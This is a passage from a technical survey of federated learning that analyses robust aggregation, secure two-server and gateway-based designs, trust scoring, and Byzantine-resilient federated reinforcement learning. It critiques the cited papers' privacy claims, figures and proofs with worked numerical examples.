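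*PRoVeFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more flexible system that needs only one honest server out of two or more. Each server holds part of the decryption key, and all must cooperate to decrypt anything. A single server can therefore protect the devices by refusing to decrypt, but it can also halt training.

The system runs Krum, the trimmed mean, FLTrust and MESAS, a detector that combines several statistical tests. To avoid sorting encrypted values, the devices multiply their updates by a common secret factor r, which changes every round. The servers calculate the differences or products that the rule needs, jointly decrypt them, and compare the decrypted values. Because r is positive and the same for every device, it doesn't change the order of these values, so the rule makes the same choice as it would without r.

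This factor, r, hides much less than the paper suggests. For FLTrust, the servers decrypt the product of r, the update and the reference update for each weight. They know the reference, so they can divide it out and get the whole update multiplied by r. They can then recover the input by dividing a neuron's weight gradients by its bias gradient, because r cancels out. With r = 7, the gradients in the earlier example become (4.2, 14.7) and 21, and the division still gives (0.2, 0.7).

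The system also adds random amounts, which must be small enough to preserve the order of the values, so the ratios remain approximately correct. Kasyap and colleagues offer a proof that the decrypted values are indistinguishable from random ones, but truly random values could not preserve the order that the filter uses.

A second problem affects every rule. As described, PRoVeFL would not keep updates private, even with honest servers. Each device publishes gᵘ for every entry u of its update, where g is public, so that the servers can check one another's work. Unlike the Pedersen commitments in RoFL, these values include no separate random number. The entries are rounded numbers from a limited range, so anyone can find u by trying values until gᵘ matches. RoFL's server does the same kind of search to read its final sums, and it takes less than a second.

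Its measurements still show how much the choice of rule affects computing time and communication. With 100,000 weights and two servers, a device took 0.18 seconds to do its part. For 100 devices, the servers took more than 100 seconds to run Krum and about 161 seconds for the encrypted part of the trimmed mean. Communication came to 13 gigabytes for Krum, 2.3 for the trimmed mean and 0.26 for FLTrust, which compares each update only with the reference. In tests on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell only slightly from about 90% when 40% of the devices were malicious.

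The claim that PRoVeFL is up to ten times faster than ELSA applies to a simple limit on each entry, not to Krum or the trimmed mean. It also compares new measurements of PRoVeFL on one 112-processor machine with times copied from the ELSA paper, whose servers were in two different US states.

### Trust, leaks and running times

The table compares the five systems. "Leaks" means what someone can learn beyond the combined update or new model.

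| System | Who must be trusted | What leaks | Rule | Time per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues' two-server system | Both servers, to follow the protocol and not collude | Pairwise distances and selected devices, to server 2 | Krum and other distance rules | Shown only in a chart (1.2 million weights, 5 devices) |
| ELSA | One server for privacy, both for a correct result | Whether each update passed | Length limit | 18.1 s (818,000 weights, 48 devices) |
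| Dual Defense | The server, every device to keep the key from it, and most devices to vote honestly | Similarity scores, to all devices | Cosine similarity above the mean | 12.4 s with training (225,000 weights, 10 devices) |
| Lancelot | The server and key centre, to follow the protocol and not collude | Pairwise distances and selected devices, to the key centre | Krum, Multi-Krum, a median by distance | 3.65 s for Krum (61,706 weights, 10 devices) |
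| PRoVeFL | One server, according to its designers | Scaled values for each weight, to the servers; searchable commitments, to everyone | Krum, trimmed mean, FLTrust, MESAS | Over 100 s for Krum (100,000 weights, 100 devices) |

The times were measured on different hardware, so they cannot be used to rank the systems by speed. ELSA has the strongest case for phones because it reveals the least and does not require all the devices to share a secret, provided that a second organisation is willing to run a server and the phones can manage the uploads. But its limit on the length of updates would still let through backdoors for rare inputs, as RoFL's did.

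## Filtering at gateways in layered edge networks

Many sensors and vehicles already reach the internet through a nearby machine such as a base station. In a layered system, this machine acts as a gateway that averages the models of the devices around it and sends one result to the central server.

In *Client-Edge-Cloud Hierarchical Federated Learning*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) had each gateway average its devices' models several times before the server averaged the gateways' models. They simulated 50 devices and five gateways, and assumed that reaching the server took ten times as long as reaching a gateway. In the digit experiment below, the server always averaged after 60 local training steps. Each device held examples of one digit, and each gateway's devices together covered all ten.

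| Local steps between gateway averages | Time to 85% accuracy | Energy used by devices |
|---|---|---|
| 60 (no extra gateway averages) | 386 s | 29.4 J |
| 15 | 177 s | 10.1 J |
| 6 | 98 s | 19.0 J |

Frequent averaging keeps the devices' models from diverging, so they need less training, but every upload to the gateway uses energy. For a larger model trained on photographs, averaging ten times at the gateway for each average at the server cut training time from about 30 hours to 14 but increased energy use by 85%.

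Gateways also reduce long-distance traffic. In a comparison in *Beyond Model Scale Limits* (2025), gateways exchanged a tenth as much data with the cloud as with their devices. But the server has to wait for the slowest gateway unless it accepts models as they arrive and controls how out of date they may be, as in *HiFlash* (2023).

A dishonest gateway is a more serious problem than a dishonest device. If it serves ten devices, it can replace the models from ten honest devices with one of its own, and the server cannot check whether the result is a true average. The gateway can also read the devices' updates unless the devices mask them.

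### SHFL's two checks

Tavallaie, Thilakarathna and colleagues (2024), in *SHFL*, filter at both levels:

1. Each device sends its gateway a model, and the gateway measures its distance from the current shared model.
2. The gateway rules out the most distant devices, up to the number of attackers it expects.
3. It picks some of the remaining devices at random to train, then averages their models in proportion to how much data they used.
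4. The server measures the distance bᵢ between each gateway's model and the shared model. If Dᵢ is the amount of data behind gateway i's model, its score is xᵢ = (Dᵢ / smallest D) · (largest b / bᵢ).
5. The server turns the scores into weights and averages the gateways' models.

For example, a gateway with ten devices and three expected attackers rules out three devices and might pick three of the other seven at random. Picking at random gives honest devices with unusual data a better chance of taking part, if they pass the distance check.

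To set the weights wᵢ, the server maximises the sum of xᵢ·log(wᵢ + 1). In the main setting, there are ten gateways, the weights add up to 10, and none may be below 0.1. If no gateway reaches that minimum, the solution is

wᵢ = 2 · (xᵢ / average score) − 1

A gateway with an average score therefore gets a weight of 1. One whose score is at most 55% of the average gets 0.1, and the server recalculates the other weights to keep the total at 10.

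Tavallaie and colleagues simulated 100 devices, ten per gateway, and selected 30 devices per round. In one attack, five or ten devices trained their models to make more errors, then scaled those models to the length of the shared model. In the other, 30 or 40 devices trained on randomly mislabelled data. The table shows the highest accuracy reached in 100 rounds when each device held examples of only one class.

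| Dataset and attack | Plain averaging | Trimmed mean | Multi-Krum | SHFL | Averaging, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 10 model attackers | 10% | 10% | 15% | 78% | 88% |
| Clothing pictures, 10 model attackers | 10% | 10% | 29% | 70% | 76% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, 10 model attackers | 11% | 10% | 31% | 49% | 50% |
| Digits, 40 mislabelling devices | 75% | 75% | 47% | 86% | 88% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, 40 mislabelling devices | 31% | 26% | 31% | 38% | 50% |

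SHFL did much better than the alternatives here, but the alternatives ran without gateways, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the filters from that of layering. On evenly spread CIFAR-10 data with mislabelling, SHFL did worse than plain averaging, reaching 41% with 30 attackers and 46% with 40, compared with 49% and 48% for averaging. The paper also lists 97% for SHFL on evenly spread clothing pictures with mislabelled data, nine points more than averaging achieved without an attack. This figure is probably an error, since it matches SHFL's result for digits.

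These best-round figures do not show at least one collapse in accuracy. Multi-Krum's best result on evenly spread digits was 97%, but in one run its accuracy dropped from 97.6% to 14.1% in a single round. SHFL stayed above 80% in the same test.

### Rewarding models that barely change

The server's check can give too much weight to gateways that have selected an attacker. In one run logged in the paper, two gateways had each done so. Together they received 34% of the total weight in the first round and 29% in the second, although an equal share would have been 20%. The server did not reduce both to the minimum until the third round. The formula gives more weight to models closer to the shared model, and these two gateways' models had been closer than the honest ones.

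A dishonest gateway could exploit this. Suppose nine honest gateways each move a model parameter by 1, and the tenth moves it by −0.1. If all ten report the same amount of data, the tenth gateway scores ten times as high as each of the others. It gets a weight of 9.1, and each honest gateway gets 0.1. The weighted average is (0.9 − 0.91)/10, or −0.001, so a small push in the wrong direction is enough to stop training. A gateway could also raise its score by exaggerating how much data its devices used, which the formula doesn't check. Tavallaie and colleagues tested only malicious devices, not malicious gateways.

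### Four ways for a gateway to cheat

*TIERSECAGG* (Joo, Hong and Shin, 2026) addresses dishonest gateways. Devices send only the direction, up or down, in which each weight should change. The gateway learns the majority vote but not the individual votes. It multiplies this vote by its number of devices, masks the result, and splits it into shares for all the gateways, which forward them to the server. The masks cancel in the total.

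A gateway could try to cheat in four ways:

- It could hand out shares that do not fit together. A joint check detects this, and the server abandons the round.
- It could tell the server one thing and the other gateways another. The protocol prevents this by giving it no separate channel to the server.
- It could later deny what it reported. The other gateways' shares are enough to reconstruct the masked report.
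- It could report a false vote in the correct form. The protocol does not detect this.

A false vote can do only limited damage because each vote is either up or down. With ten gateways of three devices each, the vote total for a weight lies between −30 and 30. A malicious gateway can change its contribution from 3 to −3, so two of them can shift the total by at most 12. They can reverse the result only if the honest total was less than 12 from zero. SHFL has no such limit because its gateways report whole models.

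Joo and colleagues tested this arrangement on movement-sensor data. Accuracy was 91.6% without an attack and 90.1% when three of the ten gateways reversed their votes. When three gateways sent inconsistent shares, the server abandoned every round because the protocol could correct bad shares from only two. Accuracy was then 18.9%, close to guessing among six activities. Joo and colleagues describe a way to identify and exclude such gateways, but they did not use it in these experiments.

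The privacy guarantee assumes that gateways follow the protocol when they handle their devices' votes, and that the server does not collude with them.

### Robust rules over group sums

Layers also allow a compromise between privacy and filtering. The devices in each group mask their updates, so the server sees only one sum per group. The server then applies a robust rule to those sums. *Secure Aggregation with Heterogeneous Quantization in Federated Learning* (2020) uses the coordinate-wise median as this rule.

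Larger groups hide each device better but let one bad device spoil a larger number of honest updates, as with bucketing. With 100 devices, five of them bad, the worst cases are as follows.

| Group size | Number of sums | Most sums the attackers can taint | Other devices in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 | 5 (20%) | 3 |
| 5 | 20 | 5 (25%) | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 (50%) | 9 |

Five tainted sums out of ten are enough to corrupt the median, because the median of an even number of values is the average of the middle two, and one of those can be a bad value of any size. In general, f bad devices among n cannot taint half of the sums if each group has fewer than n/(2f) members. Here that means fewer than ten members per group, or fewer than five if ten devices are bad.

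Even with random grouping, the chance that five bad devices all land in different groups of ten is about 33%. If the server draws new groups every round, the chance of this happening at least once in ten rounds is about 98%.

Groups of four avoid the problem, but a dishonest server can then read a victim's update by placing only three accomplices in the victim's group. Taking the median may also discard updates from up to 15 honest devices that share groups with attackers.

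If devices are grouped by gateway, five compromised sensors in one building would corrupt only one sum. But gateways in different places collect different data, so even without poisoned updates their sums vary more than those of random groups.

*Giskard* (2026) avoids group sums. To find the median of the proposed changes to a weight, small committees of participants, arranged in a tree, count how many values are below a guess, then move the guess up or down and repeat. Each count includes noise for privacy. Apart from that noise, five bad devices can change a count by at most five, wherever they are in the tree. However, the committees need a series of counts to find each median.

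### DSFL's overlapping groups

*DSFL* (Herath, Rahulamathavan and colleagues, 2025) combines groups of devices with two servers. Each device sends its model plus random noise to the first server and its model minus the same noise to the second. With ten devices, the first server draws six random groups of three, which can overlap, and a seventh group of all ten. For each group, it adds up the noisy models it received and sends the sum to the second server, which can then compute the group's average.

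A device's score is

score = sum of ‖overall average − group average‖² over all the groups it belongs to

The servers find the median score and keep the eight devices whose scores are closest to it.

The grouping can make this filter exclude the wrong devices. In the paper's example, device 3 belongs to only one small group, which it shares with devices 7 and 10, and those two devices each belong to a second group as well. Suppose device 3 sends −9 for a single weight and the other nine devices send 1. The overall average is 0, and the average of device 3's group is about −2.3, which adds 5.4 to the score of each member. Every other group adds 1. Device 3 therefore scores 5.4, while devices 7 and 10 both score 6.4. The median is 2.5, so the filter excludes the two honest devices and keeps the attacker. Drawing new groups each round should make such mistakes less persistent.

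The table shows accuracy on unevenly distributed photographs when 20% of the devices mislabelled their data and reversed their updates. DSFL builds on LSFL, an earlier two-server system.

| Dataset | Plain averaging | Median | ELSA | LSFL | DSFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 55.2% | 76.6% | 94.3% | 95.3% | 95.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.1% | 57.0% | 56.9% | 59.6% | 61.2% |

DSFL and LSFL are about equally accurate, so DSFL's main advantage is privacy. Herath and colleagues showed that in LSFL, one device working with one server could expose every other device's model. DSFL puts devices in groups of three, but two colluding members and the second server can still expose the third member's model. According to the abstract, DSFL does not depend on non-colluding servers, but its security proof assumes that the servers do not collude.

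Some of the accuracy figures are also hard to explain. On evenly spread CIFAR-100 data, DSFL reached 68.0% with 30% of devices malicious, while plain averaging reached only 55.2% with no malicious devices. The abstract compares DSFL's 97.15% on CIFAR-10 with 9.39% for plain averaging, but the second figure comes from CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes.

With ten devices, DSFL took 55.9 milliseconds per round and sent messages of 1,088 kilobytes, compared with 22.4 milliseconds and 512 kilobytes for plain averaging. These messages are too small to hold the networks used in the accuracy tests, since the digit network has about 1.2 million weights, or 4.8 megabytes at four bytes each. The ratio of the message sizes is more informative. As in other two-server systems that split each update, a device uploads about twice as much as it would without protection, or 40 megabytes per round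 for a model with five million weights.

### Trust scores over many rounds

A single round can be misleading, so some servers track devices across rounds. In DSFL, every device starts with the same credit and loses a fixed amount each round. It gains credit if the filter keeps it, loses more if the filter rejects it, and must leave once its credit runs out. Since the filter always keeps eight devices out of ten, two are penalized even in a round without an attack.

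Zatsarenko, Chuprov and colleagues, in *Trust-Based Anomaly Detection in Federated Edge Learning*, give each edge unit, such as a cash machine or a roadside computer, a reputation R. The server clusters the uploaded models and scales their distances d from the main cluster's centre so that the nearest unit gets 0 and the furthest gets 1. A unit's reputation starts at 1 − d and changes every round. The server also calculates

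trust = √(R² + (1 − d)²) − √((1 − R)² + d²)

and caps the result between 0 and 1. The printed formula has d and 1 − d the other way round, but only this version reproduces the paper's values.

In a test on bank transactions, two of ten units had false labels. After one round, their reputations were 0 and 0.13, while those of the honest units ranged from 0.54 to 1. Trust scores separated the two groups less clearly, with two honest units at only 0.11 and 0.16. Excluding the two poisoned units raised the model's AUC from 0.72 to 0.77.

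Detection was slower in a test with six units that classified traffic signs. When one unit was poisoned, it had a high reputation after the first round and stayed in training for the next two rounds. The server removed the two units with the lowest reputations each round, so it also excluded at least one honest unit. Zatsarenko and colleagues found that some honest units scored as low as poisoned ones, possibly because of uneven data.

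Late arrivals can make this worse. A gateway with a slow connection may send a model based on an old version of the shared model, which puts it further from the others. From the fourth round on, the reputation rule as printed immediately cuts the reputation of any unit with a distance above 0.5 to zero. The furthest unit always has a distance of 1, so it would lose all its reputation even if every unit were honest.

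Dropouts leave a gateway with fewer updates to average, so its result varies more and can look suspicious. They can also reduce the number of faulty devices the system can tolerate. In Joo and colleagues' system, a gateway with six devices could recover the correct vote despite three dropouts, or one dropout and one faulty device. It could not correct for two faulty devices, even with no dropouts. DSFL's algorithm penalises every device it does not select, including missing ones, so a poor connection could eventually get an honest device expelled.

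A malicious device that moves between gateways, such as a vehicle, can lower the score of each gateway it visits and leave before the server reacts. If each gateway keeps its own records, the device also arrives at each new gateway with no history.

Gouge (2025), in *Securing Multi-Layer Federated Learning*, uses movement as evidence instead. The server sees only group averages, but devices join new random groups each round. A neural network trained on attack-free averages flags the abnormal ones. Each device gains a point when its group is flagged and loses one when it is not, and the server removes any device whose score reaches

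threshold = ln(accepted risk) / ln(share of groups that contain an attacker), rounded up

If 30 of 100 devices are malicious and the devices are grouped in pairs, up to 30 of the 50 pairs contain an attacker. The chance of landing in such a pair ten times in a row is at most 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%, so the threshold for an accepted risk of 1% is 10.

This works only if groups are small or attackers are few. If 30 devices are malicious and each group has ten members, an honest device has about a 97% chance of sharing its group with an attacker, so the scores of honest devices rise almost as fast as those of malicious ones. With five malicious devices, the chance is 39%, and the scores of honest devices tend to fall.

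A sensor within range of only one gateway cannot change groups like this, but a vehicle can if the server recognises it wherever it connects. If each group consists of the devices around a real gateway, the server's record also shows where each vehicle has been.

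## Learning a shared policy without sharing observations

The models described so far recognise or predict things. A traffic light or a robot also has to choose actions, and usually nobody can supply a list of correct choices to learn from. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error instead. It repeatedly observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called a reward. A traffic-light controller, for example, could observe the queues at a junction, choose which road gets a green light, and receive a higher reward when fewer cars are waiting. An agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action for each observation. Training adjusts the policy so that actions that led to higher rewards become more likely.

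Reinforcement learning takes a lot of trial and error, so agents can learn faster together. But a trajectory, the record of one run's observations, actions and rewards, may contain a patient's treatment history or hours of video from a car. Federated reinforcement learning keeps trajectories on the devices that recorded them.

### Calculating a policy gradient

Let J be the total reward that a policy earns per run, on average. The policy gradient is the direction in which a small change to the policy's weights would raise J fastest:

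gradient of J = average over runs of R · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | oₜ)

Here π(aₜ | oₜ) is the probability the policy gives action aₜ after observation oₜ, and ∇ log π is the change in the weights that would make that action more likely. The formula multiplies these changes by R, the run's total reward, so the actions of a successful run have more influence on the update.

The probability of a trajectory depends on both the policy and how the environment responds to each action. The response probabilities do not depend on the policy's weights, so they disappear from the gradient. A device can therefore estimate the gradient from its own trajectories, without a model of its environment, and upload only that estimate. The server averages the estimates and moves the weights in the direction of the average.

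For example, suppose a policy has one weight w and two actions, and chooses the first with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). The first action gives a reward of 1 and the second gives 0. At w = 0, each action has a probability of 50%, and ∇ log π is 0.5 for the first action. A device that chose the first action in six of ten runs uploads 6 × 0.5/10 = 0.30, because the other four runs have zero reward and add nothing.

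| Device | Runs with the first action | Upload |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 of 10 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 5 of 10 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 4 of 10 | 0.20 |
| 4 (bad) | | −2.5 |

The average of the four uploads is about −0.44. With a step size of 1, applying this average lowers the chance of the good action from 50% to 39%. Applying the median, 0.225, instead raises the chance from 50% to 56%, the same result as applying the average of the honest uploads.

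### Why honest devices disagree

The three honest devices had the same policy and task, but their uploads differed by up to half because of chance. A reinforcement learner samples its actions at random, and its environment may also respond at random, so its gradient estimate varies even when the policy and task stay the same. A device that trains on a fixed dataset can get the same gradient every time by going through all its examples.

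Longer runs make this worse because every action is credited with the whole run's reward. In the example, the true gradient is 0.25 and a single run estimates it as either 0 or 0.5, so the error is as large as the gradient. If each run contained 100 such choices, the true gradient would be 25, but a single run's estimate would typically be off by about 250.

The data also changes during training, because a new policy leads to different situations. Trajectories from an earlier policy do not represent the current policy unless the algorithm reweights them.

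### FedPG-BR's filter

All this noise gives attackers room to hide. Fan, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee*, responded with FedPG-BR, a system whose filter uses a known limit on the noise. They assume that the gradient from any single run is within a distance σ of the true gradient, and that fewer than half of the devices are bad. The server then does the following with a distance limit D:

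1. It finds the uploads that have more than half of all uploads within D, counting themselves.
2. It averages these and picks whichever of them is closest to that average.
3. It keeps every upload within D of the one it picked, and averages those.

Averages over many runs are less noisy than single runs, so the server starts with a limit that shrinks as the number of runs per device, B, grows:

D = 2σ · √(V/B), where V = 2 · ln(2K/δ)

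K is the number of devices and δ is the accepted chance that an honest upload falls outside the limit. If too few uploads pass, the server repeats the filter with D = 2σ, which no honest upload can exceed. The threshold for "too few" depends on an assumed share of bad devices.

In the example, σ is 0.25. With ten runs per device and δ = 1%, D is about 0.58. The filter removes the upload of −2.5 and averages the rest to 0.25. A bad device that sent −0.25 would pass the filter and reduce the average to 0.125, which still raises the chance of the good action to 53%. With 1,000 runs per device, D falls to about 0.06, and the filter would also remove the upload of −0.25.

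Fan and colleagues proved that a bad upload that passes is at most 3σ from the true gradient. But σ has to be large enough to cover the worst possible run. With 100 choices per run, the typical error was about 250, but the largest possible error is 4,975. A limit based on the larger figure would stop very few bad uploads unless each device averaged many runs.

### Small corrections on the server

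After filtering, the server takes several small steps before it contacts the devices again. For each step, it collects one or a few new runs in its own copy of the environment. It does not use their gradient directly, which would be very noisy. Instead, it calculates how the gradient of the same run differs between the current weights w and the weights w₀ that the devices used, then adds this difference to the devices' average μ:

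v = g(run, w) − ω · g(run, w₀) + μ

The factor ω corrects for the change of policy. It is the run's probability under the old policy divided by its probability under the current one.

Suppose μ is 0.25 and the server has moved from w₀ = 0 to w = 0.2, where the good action has a probability of 55%. The true gradient is 0.2475. A new run alone would give an estimate of 0.45 if it chose the good action and 0 if it did not. With the correction, the estimate is 0.25 + 0.450 − 0.909 × 0.5 = 0.2455 if the run chose the good action and 0.25 if it did not. Most of the randomness from the choice of action cancels because it affects both gradients in the same way.

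This step requires a trustworthy server with its own environment to sample from. Ganesh, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Global Convergence Guarantees for Federated Policy Gradient Methods with Adversaries*, object that federated learning does not generally allow the server to collect samples, because this could leak data. A simulator would avoid this risk, but it would have to resemble the devices' real surroundings.

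### How much each device saves

Fan and colleagues calculated how many trajectories a device needs before the expected squared length of the gradient is at most ε. If a share α of the K devices is bad, the number is of the order of

1/(ε^(5/3) · K^(2/3)) + α^(4/3)/ε^(5/3)

With no bad devices, each device in a group of ten needs about 22% as many trajectories as it would alone, and each device in a group of a thousand needs 1%. If the share of bad devices, α, is fixed, the term containing α stays the same however many devices join.

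The formula leaves out constants that matter a great deal here. In the full theorem, the error that remains after many rounds is at most

(8/K + 96·α²·V) · σ²/((1 − α)²·B)

For an honest device working alone, the bound is 8σ²/B. For ten devices, three of them bad, the theorem's conditions make V at least 13.8, and the bound is at least 245σ²/B, about 30 times higher. So the theorem doesn't prove that an honest device gains anything by joining such a group.

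The experiments provide stronger evidence for joining. Fan and colleagues used three standard simulations: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), landing a spacecraft (LunarLander) and making a two-legged figure run (HalfCheetah). They repeated each experiment ten times. Without faults, three devices learned faster than one, and ten learned faster still.

Three of the ten devices were then made faulty. These sent random numbers, acted at random instead of following the policy, or reversed their gradients and multiplied them by 2.5. Together, the three reversed gradients have a weight of 7.5, which outweighs the seven honest devices in a plain average. On HalfCheetah, two methods that used plain averaging did worse with these ten devices than with one device alone, and did not learn at all when the faulty devices acted at random. FedPG-BR did about as well as it did with ten honest devices.

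Fan and colleagues also designed an attack on their own filter. Three malicious devices estimated the true gradient and the noise limit from their own data, then sent uploads meant to stay just inside the limit. This slowed learning only slightly, but the attackers, as described, did not choose the most harmful direction for their uploads.

### An attack on the direction of learning

*Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Fang, Wang and Gong, 2025) introduces an attack that turns the combined gradient as far as possible from the direction it would have without the attack. Earlier attacks mainly tried to move the gradient a long way. With nine of 30 devices malicious, FedPG-BR's CartPole reward fell from the maximum of 500 to 101.4 when the attackers knew every device's upload, and to 242.6 when they knew only their own. Both versions assume that the attackers know the server's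 aggregation rule.

Fang and colleagues defend against poisoning by dividing the devices into groups, each of which trains its own policy with a robust rule. To act, a device runs all the policies and takes the action that most of them choose. For continuous actions, such as a steering angle, it takes the point with the smallest total distance to the policies' choices. Five groups of six devices, each using FedPG-BR, restored the CartPole reward to 500.

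The proof behind this defence covers a much weaker attack than the one tested. It assumes nothing about the rule inside each group, so it has to allow for a single bad device that can control its group's vote. Even if all five policies agree before the attack, the proof guarantees the vote against only two bad devices. The tests had nine, enough to put at least one in every group. The robust rules within the groups must therefore have provided much of the protection, and the defence remained vulnerable when the groups used plain averaging instead.

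Grouping also reduces the benefit of learning together. Under Fan and colleagues' formula for the fault-free case, a device in a group of six needs almost three times as many trajectories as one in a group of 30. Each device must also run five policies for every decision.

### Fewer assumptions, and no server

ByzPG, from *Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence* (Jordan, Grötschla and colleagues, 2024), assumes only that the squared error of the gradient estimates is bounded on average, not in every run. This assumption is standard for policy gradient methods without attackers. In most rounds, the server uses a few runs of its own to correct the previous gradient. Occasionally, every device collects a large batch, and the server combines the gradients with a robust rule.

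To reach an expected squared gradient norm of at most ε² with K devices and no faults, ByzPG needs about 1/(K·ε³) trajectories per device, while FedPG-BR needs 1/(K^(2/3)·ε^(10/3)). With ten devices, each device running ByzPG therefore needs a tenth as many trajectories as a single device would alone. If a share α of the devices is bad, ByzPG needs an additional √α/(√K·ε³) trajectories per device, an amount that falls as more devices join. Adding devices reduces the requirement only up to a limit, because the error bound also requires each large batch to contain on the order of α/ε² trajectories, however many devices there are.

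Jordan and colleagues then removed the server with DecByzPG, in which every device sends its gradient to all the others and combines those it receives. A bad device can send different values to different devices, which would gradually make their policies diverge. To prevent this, the devices exchange their new weights several times per round, and each exchange at least halves the largest difference in weights among the honest devices that the proof covers.

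Without a server, the method works only if fewer than a quarter of devices are bad, compared with fewer than half for ByzPG. It also needs far more communication. If each of 1,000 devices sends a message to every other device, one exchange takes almost a million messages, each as large as the policy. Every device can also read every other device's gradient, which is worse for privacy than trusting one server.

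In tests on CartPole and LunarLander with three of 13 devices faulty, DecByzPG did almost as well as plain averaging did with no attack. Random actions by the faulty devices barely harmed plain averaging on CartPole but stopped it from learning on LunarLander, so results on CartPole, the easier task, are weak evidence of robustness. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a related threat, in which attackers corrupt the links between agents.

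### Getting close to the best policy

The guarantees for FedPG-BR and ByzPG concern the length of the gradient. A short gradient means that small changes to the policy no longer help much, but the policy may still be far from the best one. Ganesh and colleagues proved the first bound on how far the reward can fall below the best possible when attackers take part in policy gradient training. Their proof assumes, among other things, that the policy network can represent good policies well and that changing its weights in any direction noticeably changes its behaviour.

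Their method also avoids sampling on the server. Each device corrects its previous gradient using second derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes as the weights move, and the server only combines the results. With N devices, each needs a number of trajectories of the order of

(1/ε²) · (1/N + λ²)

ignoring logarithms, to come within ε of the best reward, apart from a gap due to the network's limits. The factor λ depends on the aggregation rule. The table shows 1/N + λ² for 100 devices, ten of them bad. One honest device alone would score 1.

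| Rule | Policy with one weight | Policy with 360 or more weights |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum-diameter averaging | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.02 | 4.5 |
| Krum | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Median | 0.32 | 111 |

Ganesh and colleagues call the trimmed mean optimal, treating a factor that depends on the policy's size as a constant. For a neural network, the proven bound for the trimmed mean is worse than the bound for a device working alone. Only minimum-diameter averaging keeps its advantage over working alone. It averages the 90 uploads that lie closest together, but finding them could mean comparing about 17 trillion possible groups.

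These are worst-case bounds, and the rules did much better in practice. With three of ten devices faulty, all six rules tested reached the maximum CartPole reward within 1,000 trajectories. On the harder task of balancing a pendulum on a sliding cart, some rules fell short of the maximum reward, but minimum-diameter averaging reached it under every attack. With ten devices, minimum-diameter averaging has only 120 groups to compare.

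### The unavoidable cost of bad devices

Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories*, studied a different way of learning, called Q-learning. Instead of adjusting a policy directly, the devices fill in a table Q with one entry for each combination of situation and action. The entry estimates the total future reward of taking that action and then acting as well as possible. Once the table is accurate, the best policy is to take the action with the highest entry. The correct table satisfies

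Q(s, a) = average reward + γ · average of the highest Q(s′, a′) in the next situation s′

where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

In most federated versions, devices update their tables many times between uploads. Maity and Mitra instead have each device keep the shared table fixed while it collects a batch of experience, which it uses to estimate the right-hand side accurately. The server combines these estimates with a form of trimmed mean and updates the table once. The number of uploads grows only logarithmically with the number of devices and the amount of data.

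If a share α of the N devices is bad and each device records T steps, the largest error in the table is of the order of

1/√(p·N·T) + α/√(p·T)

where p is how often a device encounters its rarest combination. As with the trimmed mean on ordinary data, adding devices reduces the first part but not the second if the share of bad ones stays the same. Maity and Mitra proved that no method can avoid an error of the order of α/√T, so the remedy is for each honest device to collect more data.

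The result extends to devices that each see only part of the environment. A device that has never encountered ice cannot estimate what to do on it, so the server needs enough honest devices that have encountered each situation. A low overall share of bad devices is not sufficient if most of the devices that have encountered ice are bad.

The analysis applies to tables, which grow quickly with the number of things an agent observes. For a junction with four roads and queues of 0 to 20 cars on each, the table would have to cover 194,481 situations. Neural networks avoid such tables, but the analysis's guarantees do not apply to them.

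### Microgrids with a partly shared policy

*Byzantine-Resilient Federated Multi-Agent Optimization Framework for Cyber-Secure Interconnected Microgrids* (2026) applies a shared policy to microgrids, local electricity networks that can run on their own. Microgrids have different numbers of batteries, controllable lines and connections to neighbours, so their sets of actions differ and they cannot share a whole policy.

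The microgrids instead share an encoder, a network that turns observations into a compact summary. Each microgrid also has a private network that uses this summary to choose actions. The microgrid uploads only the change in its encoder, its recent average reward and a score for how well it detects attacks. The server combines the encoder changes with a Byzantine-resilient rule, and the system adds noise for differential privacy.

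Keeping the last part of the policy private hides how many batteries or lines a microgrid controls. But the encoder reads the observations directly, so its updates may still reveal them, which makes the added noise important. Each microgrid reports its own reward and detection score, so a malicious one could lie about both.

### False observations and different surroundings

A device running unmodified software can still learn a bad policy if an attacker falsifies its inputs. *Local Environment Poisoning Attacks on Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Rathi and Etesami, 2023) gives the example of an attacker who buys a connected device and feeds false signals to its sensors. In the paper's experiments, one malicious device altered its rewards by a limited amount and then trained on them, which was enough to poison groups of three or four devices under plain averaging. The damage was clear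 on CartPole but smaller on some other tasks.

The experiments used a large share of bad devices and a server with no defence, so they do not show that the attack would defeat FedPG-BR. The two-action example shows how it might. If false readings made the second action look like the successful one, the device would upload about −0.25. FedPG-BR's filter would accept this upload with ten runs per device but reject it with 1,000.

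However, an honest device would also upload about −0.25 if the second action really were better at its location, such as a junction with an unusual layout. The server cannot distinguish the two cases by their uploads. Collecting more data tightens the filter, so it excludes the honest device more reliably. FedPG-BR, ByzPG and Ganesh and colleagues' method all assume that every device faces the same environment.

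*Selfish Cooperation Towards Low-Altitude Economy* (2026) relaxes this assumption for companies providing services in low-altitude airspace. Its filter raises its limit when the providers' gradients move further apart, to accept honest differences. In a simulation with two faulty providers out of five, it consistently identified three good ones. A higher limit also lets attackers' gradients differ more without being rejected, especially if their own uploads can help raise it.

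Fang and colleagues simulated differences between the devices' surroundings by adding a little random noise to each device's rewards. Their voting method still worked, while FedPG-BR's reward fell below 100 under their attack. But random noise averages out over many runs, so this test doesn't cover lasting differences, such as junctions with different layouts.

### What the gradients reveal

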